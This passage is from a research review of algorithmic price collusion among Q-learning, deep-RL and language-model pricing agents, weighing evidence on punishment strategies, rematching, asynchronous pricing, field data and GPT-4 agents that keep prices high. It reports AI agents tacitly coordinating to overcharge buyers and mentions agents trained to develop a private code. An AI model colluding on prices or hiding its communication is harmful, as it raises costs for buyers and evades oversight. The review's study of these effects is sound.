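The seller earns more by always charging the low price, because the rival raises its price again after each punishment and the seller can then undercut it again. The impulse-response test would miss this and make the rival's threat look effective, because it checks only a single undercut, which loses money.

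Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel make this objection more generally in *Artificial Collusion*, showing that strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same price cut and recovery. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the paper concludes that a systematic test has to check every deviation, and it does this for a market with only two prices. In that market, the agents did not systematically learn collusive strategies, and many of the high prices were not part of a collusive equilibrium.

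The agent's own policy may also cause part of the loss. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that agents can learn to punish themselves through reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. An undercut would then look unprofitable even if the rival ignored it. Self-punishment wouldn't deter a firm free to choose a new plan, because the best plan against a rival that never reacts is to undercut in every round.

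### A forced price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that an agent's price rise leads to an aggressive price war just as a price cut does. If agents retaliate to stop cheating, they should have no reason to punish a rival for charging more.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent to charge the monopoly price of 1.925 for a single round. This raises the profit of a rival charging 1.775 from 0.32 to about 0.40 in that round. Yet in 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival then cut its price, on average to about 1.51.

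The agents therefore don't seem to recognise cheating as such. They might still deter it, because a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices also punishes undercutting. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. But they found that agents may also settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise moves away from those. This suggests that agents punish departures from whatever prices they reach, whether or not those prices are profitable.

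### High prices without threats

A *myopic* agent has a discount factor of 0 and maximizes only its reward in the current round, so the threat of later punishment can't stop it from undercutting. If myopic agents settle on high prices, they have failed to learn to compete.

Suppose a myopic agent once earned 0.21 by charging 1.60 while its rival charged the Nash price. The rival has since raised its price to 1.775, and the agent earns 0.32 by charging the same. It would now earn 0.35 by charging 1.60, but it still values that price at 0.21 and will try it again only by chance.

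*Counterfactual updating* fixes this. After every round, the agent works out what each of its other prices would have earned and corrects all its estimates together. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) found that myopic agents that learn this way end up at the competitive price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) similarly points to insufficient exploration as one cause of high prices.

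Banchio and Mantegazza (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two agents can keep making such errors together. Both agents learn from the same joint actions, so their errors are correlated, an effect Banchio and Mantegazza call *spontaneous coupling*. In the example, the rival may have tried low prices during the same price war and formed the same outdated view of them. Neither agent then cuts its price, and each one's high price keeps the other's profitable. The agents in the model have no memory, so they can't punish a rival for cutting its price.

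High prices can therefore arise without threats, but Calvano's agents may still make them. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano's team replies to Asker and colleagues by attributing the difference to how agents explore, and argues that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion. An explanation based on poor learning must also account for why most of the extra profit disappeared in the control groups without memory or patience.

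### The best possible deviation

The most direct test is to compute the best strategy against a frozen partner. An agent with 15 prices and 225 states has $15^{225}$ possible policies, more than $10^{264}$, which is far too many to try one by one. But a frozen partner is a fixed part of the environment, so dynamic programming can find the best policy exactly. If $F(s)$ is the price the partner charges in state $s$, and $\pi$ is the agent's profit in one round, the best achievable value satisfies

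$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p, F(s)) + \delta\, V(p, F(s))\right]$$

The two prices $(p, F(s))$ form the next state. If an agent's own policy achieves this value, no deviation of any length can improve on it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved this problem for all 2,048 agents in their 1,024 pairs. The best response earned an average of 17.5% more than the agent's own policy, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so.

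Undercutting alone can't explain a gain this large. In a typical pair each firm earns about 0.32 per round, so a 17.5% gain raises that to about 0.38. A firm earns 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price, and at most 0.353 in a round when its partner charges 1.775. The best strategy must therefore lead the partner to charge more than usual in at least some rounds. It probably exploits odd entries in rarely trained parts of the partner's table, and a real competitor would have trouble finding this strategy without seeing that table.

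These gains may be consistent with the equilibrium play that Calvano and colleagues found in about half of their sessions, because the tests differ. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand the earlier test as changing one action, only in states that the agents normally visit, and assuming that the agent then returns to its own policy. The seller in the example would pass that test because a single undercut lowers its total from 60.0 to 59.2, even though always charging the low price would raise it to 61.0.

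This reading is probably correct. Calvano and colleagues say they calculated the true Q-values by solving linear equations, which works if the agent keeps its own policy afterwards. Computing a full best response isn't a linear problem, because it requires a maximum in every state. They also report that a single suboptimal action loses 0.2% on average in the states agents normally visit, but 1.8% across all states. A plan that gained 1.8% in every round would be worth $1.8\% / (1 - 0.95) = 36\%$ in total, so small one-step losses are compatible with a gain of 17.5%.

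If so, "about half" is an upper limit on the share of sessions in equilibrium. The earlier figures also don't support Denicolo's claim that, in sessions that are not in equilibrium, the average gain from playing a best response is less than 0.1%. Denicolo, a member of Calvano's team, made the claim in slides published by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Shorter training also explains part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with Calvano's full stopping rule, and the average gain fell to 10.4%. The one-round undercut was unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but full training is unlikely to remove the gain altogether.

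Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because agents never try to deviate. That claim is too strong for agents trained on Calvano's schedule. After the first million rounds, each agent still makes about 4,600 random choices, so it has plenty of experience with single undercuts. But it rarely tries any particular sequence of unusual prices, and the profitable plans are likely to require one.

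### Returning from anywhere

When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so it is possible to trace where every starting state ends up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of 1,024 pairs, every starting state led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. These pairs therefore return to their old prices after any disturbance. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials, taking about 5 rounds. Pairs of random Q-tables also returned in 70% of trials, but took about 14 rounds.

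Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their central evidence against a punishment scheme. It shows that recovery alone proves little, but Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92% of their sessions return from every state, and took that as a sign that their agents reliably restart cooperation.

Agents that always return to high prices can still deter undercutting. One simple strategy, *win-stay lose-shift*, charges the high price after a round in which both sellers charged the same price, and the low price after a round in which they differed. Two sellers that use it return to high prices within two rounds from any starting point. If an undercut earns 4 instead of 5, always charging the low price against this strategy is worth about 51, compared with 60 for cooperating, and no other plan does better than cooperating. The profit a seller loses before prices recover is what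 deters undercutting, so the final prices aren't enough to judge the threat.

Learning agents can find this strategy. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies Q-learners in a market simple enough that their strategies can be read, and reports that the most successful ones learn win-stay lose-shift. But in the 15-price market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no clear structure in the learned tables. They also wrote simple punishment rules by hand that fit into a table of the same size, so the agents could have represented such a rule even if they didn't learn one.

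### New partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched frozen agents from separate training runs in 2,000 random pairs, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched agents that were still learning. Those agents' profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. When both firms charge the same price, a price index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.22, so the initial drops in the two studies are about the same size.

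High prices in this market are therefore a convention that works mainly with the original partner, much like the habits that joint policy correlation measures in game-playing agents. But a convention can still include a real threat of punishment. Suppose one pair has learned to charge 1.78 and punish any other price, and another pair has learned to do the same at 1.82. If the pairs swap partners, each agent keeps seeing prices it has learned to punish, so it keeps punishing them.

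Lopes de Moraes and De Losso addressed this by rematching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. But they averaged over all 225 starting states. If both original pairs had settled on the same constant price, a new pair that started there would keep charging it, because both agents had learned to repeat it. That is only one of the 225 starting states, so it hardly affects the average. Starting the new pairs at the shared price and then forcing an undercut would be more informative.

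Collusion that survives rematching also doesn't prove that agents retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion carries over to new partners when each agent observes only its own last price. Such agents can't respond to a rival's price cut because they don't see it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each agent with a scripted partner that uses a trigger strategy. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut this partner and permanently ended the cooperation. These agents did not recognise a partner that would punish them. But they were frozen, so they couldn't learn from the punishment, and the test provides little evidence about whether they would punish another agent.

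*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* gives stronger evidence that some agents do deter undercutting. It describes 1,000 policies from Q-learning and the best response to each. When the agents had only four prices, the policies formed three distinct groups. Some were competitive, some colluded with their partner but were easy to exploit, and some kept colluding even with an opponent that played a best response. An opponent earns the most against the last group by colluding, so these policies do deter undercutting. The average gain of 17.5% may therefore hide large differences between agents. With 15 prices, though, the study counts a policy as robust if it ranks in the top third, which is a relative standard. It also found no *credible* threats, meaning threats that an agent would benefit from carrying out.

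The same study tests whether firms would choose such agents for their own profit. Each firm picks a type of trained policy and a learning rate, and its agent then meets a partner from a different training run. With learning off, most pairs in a small sample earned less than they would have by competing. With learning on, the firms' equilibrium choices led to a profit index of about 0.5 to 0.7 within 10,000 rounds, so agents can rebuild collusion with a new partner fairly quickly, at least under favourable conditions. The agents in these tests had optimistic starting values, which can raise prices by themselves. Collusion was weaker with pessimistic starting values, and it did not persist when one firm's costs were 20% lower than the other's.

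### Agents that learn faster

Frick replaced the Q-tables with *soft actor-critic*, a method that rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. Its neural networks can set any price in a range, and experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. In 100 training runs of 50,000 rounds (about six years at one price change an hour), the average profit index reached about 0.30. That is less than two agents would earn by pricing at random, although about one run in ten ended above 0.50.

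A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. Frick's abstract presents this as 36% of simulations, but the figure is a share of agents, and each simulation has two. The share of simulations in which both agents are deterred could be much lower, because the undercut must be unprofitable in both tests.

The share was even higher, 41%, after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level. At the Nash price, no one-round deviation raises an agent's profit, so agents can pass the test without having learned to punish. Their responses to the undercut are more informative. In the cases that passed, prices fell for a round after the undercut and then gradually recovered.

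Frick also notes that profitable undercuts typically gain only hundredths of a percent, but this figure is an average over 100 rounds. At a profit index of 0.30, an unpunished undercut raises profit by about 0.9% in one round, or about 0.01% over 100 rounds. The gains are small because prices are fairly low and the deviation is short, so they are not evidence that the agents are close to equilibrium.

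Of the undercuts that were unprofitable for one round, 83% remained so when the agent repeated the same price for five rounds, so about 30% of all tested undercuts were unprofitable over both lengths. Frick also tried one-round deviations to other prices and found that on average none did better than the standard undercut. But these checks don't include plans that adapt to the rival's response, and the main results don't include a full best response. In the earlier example, undercutting for five rounds lost money, although undercutting permanently was profitable. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a few simple deviations are unprofitable, which is weaker than Frick's description of the high prices as "mutual best responses".

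One of the trained pairs does look more like it has a real threat. After a small price cut, the agents gradually return to high prices. After a larger one, they move to a price close to the Nash level and stay there. Their response depends on the size of the cut, so they can't simply be returning to the same prices from any starting point. Frick says that other runs are similar, with either one or two resting points where prices settle, but doesn't give the share that have two.

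### What would settle the dispute

On the current evidence, most Q-learning pairs in the standard market respond to a simple undercut in ways that make it unprofitable, but few, if any, are in exact equilibrium. Whether that counts as learned collusion depends partly on how strict the standard is. Human cartels would probably also fail a test in which a member knows exactly how the others will react to every price and can plan infinitely far ahead.

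It would help to run a larger best-response test on many pairs trained to Calvano's full stopping rule, and to report each pair's prices next to its possible gain from deviating. If the pairs with the highest prices had the least to gain, deterrence would be a more plausible explanation of those prices. An exact calculation shows only that a profitable deviation exists, so researchers could also train a new learner against each frozen agent to see whether it finds one within a realistic time.

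Researchers could test whether the responses hold prices up by removing those responses. In a pair that has settled on high prices, they could edit one agent's table so that it keeps charging its usual price after an undercut, then let the other agent learn and explore again. Unedited pairs would serve as a control. If prices fell much faster in the edited pairs, retaliation must have been supporting the high prices. If prices fell equally fast or not at all in both groups, the agents' failure to find better prices would be the more likely explanation.

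### What buyers pay

Buyers pay the same price whether the firms learned to collude or failed to compete. If both firms charge 1.775, about 20% above the Nash price of 1.473, the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 17%. The average potential buyer loses about 0.27 in value, while the two firms together gain about 0.20 per potential buyer.

Agents can overcharge buyers without threatening to punish rivals for price cuts. Frick mentions that agents trained with PPO reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever their rival did. A competitor could easily have exploited them, but until one appeared, buyers would have paid almost as much as they do with Calvano's agents. The cause of high prices matters more for how long they last and which remedies could lower them than for how much buyers pay in the meantime.

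## Whether the result holds for other algorithms and in real markets

Most pricing experiments so far have used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence of widespread use of this method in real pricing. Firms have at least tried more powerful methods. Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, cites a field experiment on Alibaba's Tmall platform in which deep reinforcement learning priced goods more successfully than human experts did. The collusion result therefore matters outside simulations only if it also holds for other algorithms and in messier markets.

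### Neural networks instead of tables

Neural networks generalise between nearby prices, so they should learn faster than tabular methods. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Hettich found that deep Q-learners colluded significantly faster than tabular ones. Frick still considers deep Q-learners too slow to collude within a commercially plausible time.

With networks, researchers can also simulate larger markets. With ten firms and 15 prices, each agent's table would need $15^{11}$ cells, more than eight trillion. Collusion disappeared in Hettich's larger markets, which had up to ten firms, but agents colluded more effectively after Hettich redesigned how the market was described to them. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a similar result by Kitamura and Fujita for three firms, whose agents could collude more strongly when they saw only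 the two lowest prices. Having many competitors may therefore protect buyers less than the tabular experiments suggest.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several algorithms over 50 training runs each. Tabular agents trained for two million rounds and neural networks for 200,000. A run counted as dispersed if the two firms' prices differed by more than a fifth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Any other run counted as collusive if its price index was above 0.05. The table shows the results for the standard market as percentages of runs.

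| Algorithm | Competitive | Collusive | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| Deep Q-learning | 38 | 62 | 0 |
| PPO, continuous prices | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| PPO, discrete prices | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic | 12 | 80 | 8 |

The choice of algorithm matters, but 0.05 is a very low threshold for collusion. On Calvano's price grid, two firms that both charge 1.505 are in a one-round equilibrium with an index of 0.07, so they would count as colluding. Deep Q-learners had an average index close to zero even though 62% of their runs counted as collusive. Deng and colleagues also chose the networks' settings by how quickly an agent found the Nash price against a rival that always charged it. This favours settings that respond well to a competitive rival, and may have made the networks look less collusive than they otherwise would.

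In another of their markets, buyers choose the cheaper firm but each firm can supply at most 0.6 units. Demand is $1-p$ and production is free. Every run of PPO and deep Q-learning counted as collusive there, as did 98% of runs with soft actor-critic and 94% with tabular Q-learning. Deng and colleagues take the Nash price to be 0, as it would be without the capacity limit. But if one firm charges 0, the other can charge 0.20, serve the buyers left over, and earn

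$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.20 - 0.60) = 0.04$$

instead of nothing, so a price of 0 is not an equilibrium. In the actual equilibrium, both firms pick prices at random between about 0.07 and 0.20. Their average price is about 0.095, which gives an index of 0.19 on the scale that Deng and colleagues use. Fully competitive firms would therefore count as colluding in this market. The deep Q-learners' average index of 0.3 to 0.4 is still higher than that, so some of the excess may be real.

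*By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) has a similar problem. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues trained three or five sellers with PPO or deep Q-learning for 10,000 episodes of 365 rounds and found high prices in every setting. On average, prices exceeded the monopoly price of 1.50, which is a warning sign because colluding firms gain nothing by charging more than that.

The likely cause is the way buyers choose. In one setting, seller $i$ gets a share of buyers equal to

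$$d_i = \frac{2 - p_i}{\sum_j (2 - p_j)}$$

and each unit costs 1. These shares always add up to 1, so with the reward formula in the paper, no buyer ever goes without. Setting the slope of each seller's profit to zero gives a one-round Nash price of 1.60 for three sellers and 1.56 for five. Sellers can therefore exceed the supposed monopoly price simply by competing. This would also explain why prices hardly changed when Schlechtinger and colleagues hid rivals' prices from the agents, since an agent can't punish a price cut that it doesn't see. In the setting where every buyer takes the cheapest offer, their competitive benchmark of 1.01 is correct, and prices still stayed above it, though they varied more.

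*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) simulates firms that sell a limited stock before a deadline, as airlines do. Independent PPO and deep Q-learning agents competed briefly, then settled on collusive prices and quickly returned to them after a forced deviation. But agents can return to high prices without having learned to punish undercutting. Punishment is also a less natural explanation for high prices in this market, because no time remains to punish a firm that undercuts just before the deadline.

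Some deep-learning agents don't collude. According to *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (2024), Wang trained agents with a policy-gradient method that converged to the competitive Nash equilibrium. Prices can also depend on the agents' goals. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes a study by Han in which agents that were averse to earning less than their rivals priced close to the Nash level, while agents that tolerated it tended towards higher prices.

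### Firms that reprice at different times

In the standard test, both firms change their prices at the same time. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, instead had each firm change its price at its own random times. They trained two independent DDPG agents, with no shared critic, in the standard market with every price lowered by 1. In some versions, a firm saw its rival's price only after a delay.

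| When firms set prices | Delay in seeing the rival's price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Together, every 0.5 time units | None | 0.69 |
| At random, once per time unit on average | None | 0.36 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| At random | 1 | 0.28 |
| At random | 2 | 0.30 |

Random timing alone reduced the index by 48%. Each figure averages five training runs, and results varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the small rise at the longest delay means little. The agents that repriced at the same time also set twice as many prices per episode, which could have helped them learn to collude. But when Murthy and Pandey doubled how often the randomly timed agents repriced, on average, the index was still only 0.40.

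Murthy and Pandey's explanation is that agents that reprice together can respond to each other's moves immediately, as in tit-for-tat, whereas random timing and delays leave them reacting to old information. They didn't test this by forcing an agent to cut its price. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, also found that random timing hampers collusion between Q-learners, especially those without memory. Agents without memory can't retaliate, so random timing must do more than weaken the threat of retaliation. It may also break the coupling that keeps two learners making the same mistakes.

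The remaining index of about 0.3 may not be collusion either. When a firm's price stays fixed while its rival responds, the one-round Nash price is the wrong benchmark, as it was in Klein's turn-taking market. Suppose one firm in the standard market sets its price first, and the other then chooses its best response:

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that moves first | 1.64 | 0.237 |
| Firm that responds | 1.55 | 0.295 |
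| Both firms at the one-round Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 0.223 |

Both firms charge and earn more, although neither threatens the other. The average price gives an index of 0.26. With random clocks, each firm leads part of the time, so ordinary price leadership probably explains some of what remains.

In a further test, Murthy and Pandey cut demand by 60% for a sixth of the episode. Prices fell and didn't recover, which they attribute to a breakdown in implicit signalling. But neither the average price nor the fall in earnings is evidence that cooperation broke down. The average price index was 0.34, higher than the 0.28 without the cut. Earnings fell by 7.5%, which they attribute to the shock, but losing that much demand would lower earnings by 10% even if prices stayed the same.

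With clocks five times as fast as in the main tests, the critics became unstable in two of the five runs and pushed prices far above the monopoly level. The other three runs had an index of about 0.35, but the average across all five was 1.03, which looks like perfect collusion. Results from deep learners are hard to interpret unless researchers report each run separately.

### Rivals that train together

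Competing shops may buy pricing software from the same supplier, which could train their agents together, using MADDPG or MAPPO. Whether this leads to collusion depends more on the reward than on the critic. Suppose both firms in the standard market charge 1.70. If one firm alone raises its price by 0.01, it loses about 0.0025 per round, but if both do, each gains about 0.0028.

A MADDPG actor adjusts only its own price and follows only its own reward, so one-round profit pushes it towards a lower price even though its critic sees both prices. A central critic might still help agents learn to respond to each other over many rounds. But a supplier that rewards each agent with the average profit of all its customers has built a cartel, because training then pushes prices up directly.

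QMIX always trains agents on a single team reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (2025) compares it with MADDPG and independent deep Q-learning, and praises QMIX for avoiding "destructive spirals". That praise is reasonable if the agents all set prices for one firm, but if they represent competing firms, the spirals are price wars, which benefit buyers.

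Amma's comparison of three simulated sellers does not reliably show that central critics help rivals earn more. Average profit was higher with the two methods that use central critics, MAPPO (0.91) and MADDPG (0.79), than with independent DDPG (0.62). But the standard deviations across ten training runs were 0.72, 0.69 and 1.12, all much larger than the gap of 0.29 between the best and worst of these methods, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Amma also describes the training goal both as each seller's own profit and as the average profit of all sellers, and only the second would make the sellers a cartel by design. The comparison has no Nash benchmark, so it cannot show whether the higher profits come from coordination or from prices that suit demand better.

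*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) studies public tenders, in which the lowest bid wins. Each bidder offers either a fair price or one that is 30% higher. With two identical bidders, each earns 0.25 if both bid fairly and 0.325 if both bid high, but if only one bids fairly, it earns 0.50. The threat of a permanent return to fair bidding deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 0.70. With five bidders, the threshold rises to about 0.93, because a lone undercutter takes the whole contract instead of a fifth of it.

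They compared MAPPO and deep Q-learning with three *bandit* algorithms, which estimate the average reward of each action and ignore rivals' past actions. The table shows how often, in percent, identical bidders all made the same offer.

| Algorithm | Two bidders: both fair | Two bidders: both high | Five bidders: all fair | Five bidders: all high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 52 | 10 | 24 | 1 |
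| Deep Q-learning | 37 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 70 | 3 | 35 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling bandit | 72 | 4 | 41 | 1 |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) bandit | 40 | 58 | 34 | 43 |

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that lowest-price tenders generally resist tacit coordination. Their game captures a real obstacle to coordination, since a single fair bid defeats all the high ones. But each agent trained on only 100 auctions, while the agents in Calvano's experiments typically needed several hundred thousand rounds. The deep Q-learners had not moved far from random play, in which two bidders would both bid high 25% of the time and both bid fairly 25% of the time. The results show that coordination is rare early in training, but they provide little evidence about what longer training would produce.

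The UCB agents are the exception. UCB picks the action with the highest average reward plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so it doesn't explore at random. The agents also have no memory and can't punish anyone. Two identical agents that start alike will keep making the same choices, and in the two-bidder game their choices matched 98% of the time. They learn that bidding high together earns 0.325 and bidding fairly together earns 0.25, but they almost never discover that undercutting earns 0.50.

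Noise should weaken this effect by making the agents' experiences differ. Schlechtinger and colleagues describe a study by Hansen and colleagues in which UCB pricing agents showed this pattern, charging supracompetitive prices when their data contained little noise. In the tenders with five bidders of unequal strength, UCB agents all bid high only 8% of the time. Rival firms that run the same software with the same settings could still face this problem if their costs and data are similar enough.

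Joint training can also prepare agents for the particular rivals they will face. Q-learners mostly stopped charging high prices when they met agents from other training runs, but a supplier that trained two rivals' agents in the same simulation and then sold them to those rivals would remove this obstacle to collusion. The critical review *Algorithmic Collusion* adds that shared pricing algorithms could reduce the effective number of sellers. If four shops used two suppliers, and each supplier maximised its customers' joint profit, the market could behave more like one with two sellers.

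*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning parameters as a game between the algorithms' designers, and argues that highly collusive prices require the designers to choose those parameters together. On this view, apparent tacit collusion between programs is explicit collusion between the people who designed them. Joint design makes collusion easier but may not be necessary, since the firms in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* could reach collusive profits even though each chose its policy separately.

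### Electricity and the limits of the grid

Power companies bid against the same few rivals every day, so electricity markets are a natural place to look for collusion. Researchers also use learning agents to predict the effects of energy policy. For example, *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo et al., 2026) uses independent PPO agents to estimate what would happen if Italy removed carbon costs from the bids of some gas plants. If such agents learned to collude, their markups would affect the estimated costs.

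In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators in a network of seven locations. Each agent chose how steeply its bids rose above its true cost as output increased. The operator then bought the cheapest combination of bids that met demand without overloading the lines. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds with a multi-agent version of TD3, an algorithm related to DDPG, and their critics could use joint market information.

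The experiment covered 18 combinations of demand, cost differences and line limits. Without line limits, prices were modestly above the level that would result if all generators bid their true costs, and with limits they were much further above it. The four generators can supply 157 megawatts, and the highest demand is 96 megawatts. The market can therefore meet demand without any one generator when lines have no limits, but when they do, some locations may depend on a particular generator, which can then raise its bid without help from its rivals.

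Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested three cases with line limits more closely because these looked most suspicious. In each case, they forced one agent to switch to the bid that maximised its immediate profit. Rivals responded by lowering their bids and later raising them again in the two cases with low demand, but not in the third, which had medium demand.

When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with almost no memory or patience, this retaliation disappeared, but bids didn't systematically fall. They regard the two low-demand cases as consistent with tacit collusion, though partly due to the generators' market power. Market power seems to be the more important cause. Agents that couldn't retaliate bid about as high as agents that could, so retaliation is probably not what keeps prices up. In the main results, markups were also lower when demand was low, so the retaliation appeared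 where prices were less inflated.

Two suspicious cases out of three don't show how common collusion would be across electricity markets. The contribution of the central critics is also unknown, because there was no comparison with independent learners.

### Petrol stations, pharmacies and online shops

The strongest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues examined in 2023. Frick reports that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly when only one station did. In the standard market, a margin one third above the Nash level would give a price index of about 0.35.

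Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, Assad's team looked for characteristic pricing patterns and identified widespread adoption from 2016. A station could therefore be mistaken for an adopter if its pricing changed for another reason, such as a new manager. Random errors would usually hide an effect, but errors could create a false one if the other change also raised margins.

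Better software may also raise margins without collusion. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that firms may introduce better models of demand at the same time as learning algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The result for lone adopters is good evidence against this explanation, because a better demand model should help a station even if its rival doesn't have one. But neighbouring stations might both adopt the software when local conditions change in a way that also raises margins. They might also buy from the same supplier, in which case joint training or shared data could explain the increase. The same question arises when landlords take rent recommendations from the same program.

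Margins rose gradually over about two years after adoption, which Assad and colleagues interpret as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. Stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years allowed roughly 17,500 changes, far fewer than the million or so rounds in Calvano's experiments. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they must have learned much faster or trained beforehand. Frick notes that people have taken about as long to reach collusion, so managers may have learned to coordinate through the software.

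Brown and MacKay studied five online pharmacies that changed their prices at different frequencies. According to *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, they argue that all firms can charge more even if only one adopts better pricing technology. The example with a leader and a follower shows how this can happen. A slow firm has less to gain from cutting its price if it knows its faster rival will respond. Prices can then rise without punishment or joint learning, and a ban on agreements between firms wouldn't address the cause.

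Musolff examined data on the Buy Box, the offer that Amazon features on a product's page. Schlechtinger and colleagues report that sellers' repricing programs avoided constant undercutting by regularly raising their prices. This resembles the price cycles in Klein's market, which can arise even under competition. A seller can also write such a rule by hand, for example "undercut the cheapest rival until the price reaches 10, then go back to 15". Regular price rises are therefore not evidence that the programs learned to collude.

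Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using price data alone. It would help to have records of when each firm adopted its software, who supplied it and whether it kept learning after adoption. Researchers could also compare rivals' responses to unplanned price cuts, such as those caused by a software fault, with the responses in the forced-cut tests.

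## Collusion and unplanned coordination among language-model agents

A language-model agent can set a plausible price in its first round because it has already learned from a vast amount of text and then been trained to follow instructions. Its owner describes the task in ordinary words, and the agent replies with an action. In the market experiments below, the agents' networks don't change between rounds. The agents adapt only because each new prompt includes the results of earlier rounds.

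This removes a major objection to the Q-learning experiments, that few firms could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for an agent to learn. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that the same language model can work in many different markets without costly training for each. Language-model agents can also already talk to each other in English, whereas Alice and Bob in MADDPG's covert communication task had to develop a private code through training.

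The causes of the agents' behaviour are harder to find, though. An agent may keep its price high because of its earlier training, the wording of its prompt, or what its rivals did in previous rounds. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing the model, the prompt or the rivals while keeping the other two fixed.

### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, an upper limit on prices, and notes it had written to itself. It also saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It didn't know the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

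Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority. One version also instructed the agent to explore different strategies, but with the caveat that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second prompt charged an average of 1.69, a price index of 0.48. Agents with the first prompt charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. The model and the market were the same, so the prompts' wording caused the difference.

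When asked, the first group of agents consistently answered that lower prices sell more, so they had this information. But the two prompts differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which phrase mattered. One plausible explanation is that the first prompt discourages costly experiments, and an agent that avoids them can't discover that a lower price would earn more. This explains prices above the monopoly level better than collusion does.

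The agents also responded to their rivals. When Fish and colleagues gave each firm a different prompt, the agent with the first prompt charged less than it did against a rival with the same prompt. It still charged more and earned less than its new rival.

In another test, they changed the second prompt to include an instruction that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction doesn't specify how impatient to be. Even fairly impatient firms can sustain the monopoly price in this market, so a perfectly rational agent could have followed the instruction and kept its price high.

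The result also appeared with a newer model than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70.

### Do the agents expect a price war?

The agents' notes may explain the high prices. Some include plans to avoid a price war, and such plans are more common with the first prompt. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affect prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, deleted the agent's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose its price again.

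Over 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the old notes could have changed prices by itself, but it can't explain the 0.077 difference in prices between the two kinds of sentence, which is about 17% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

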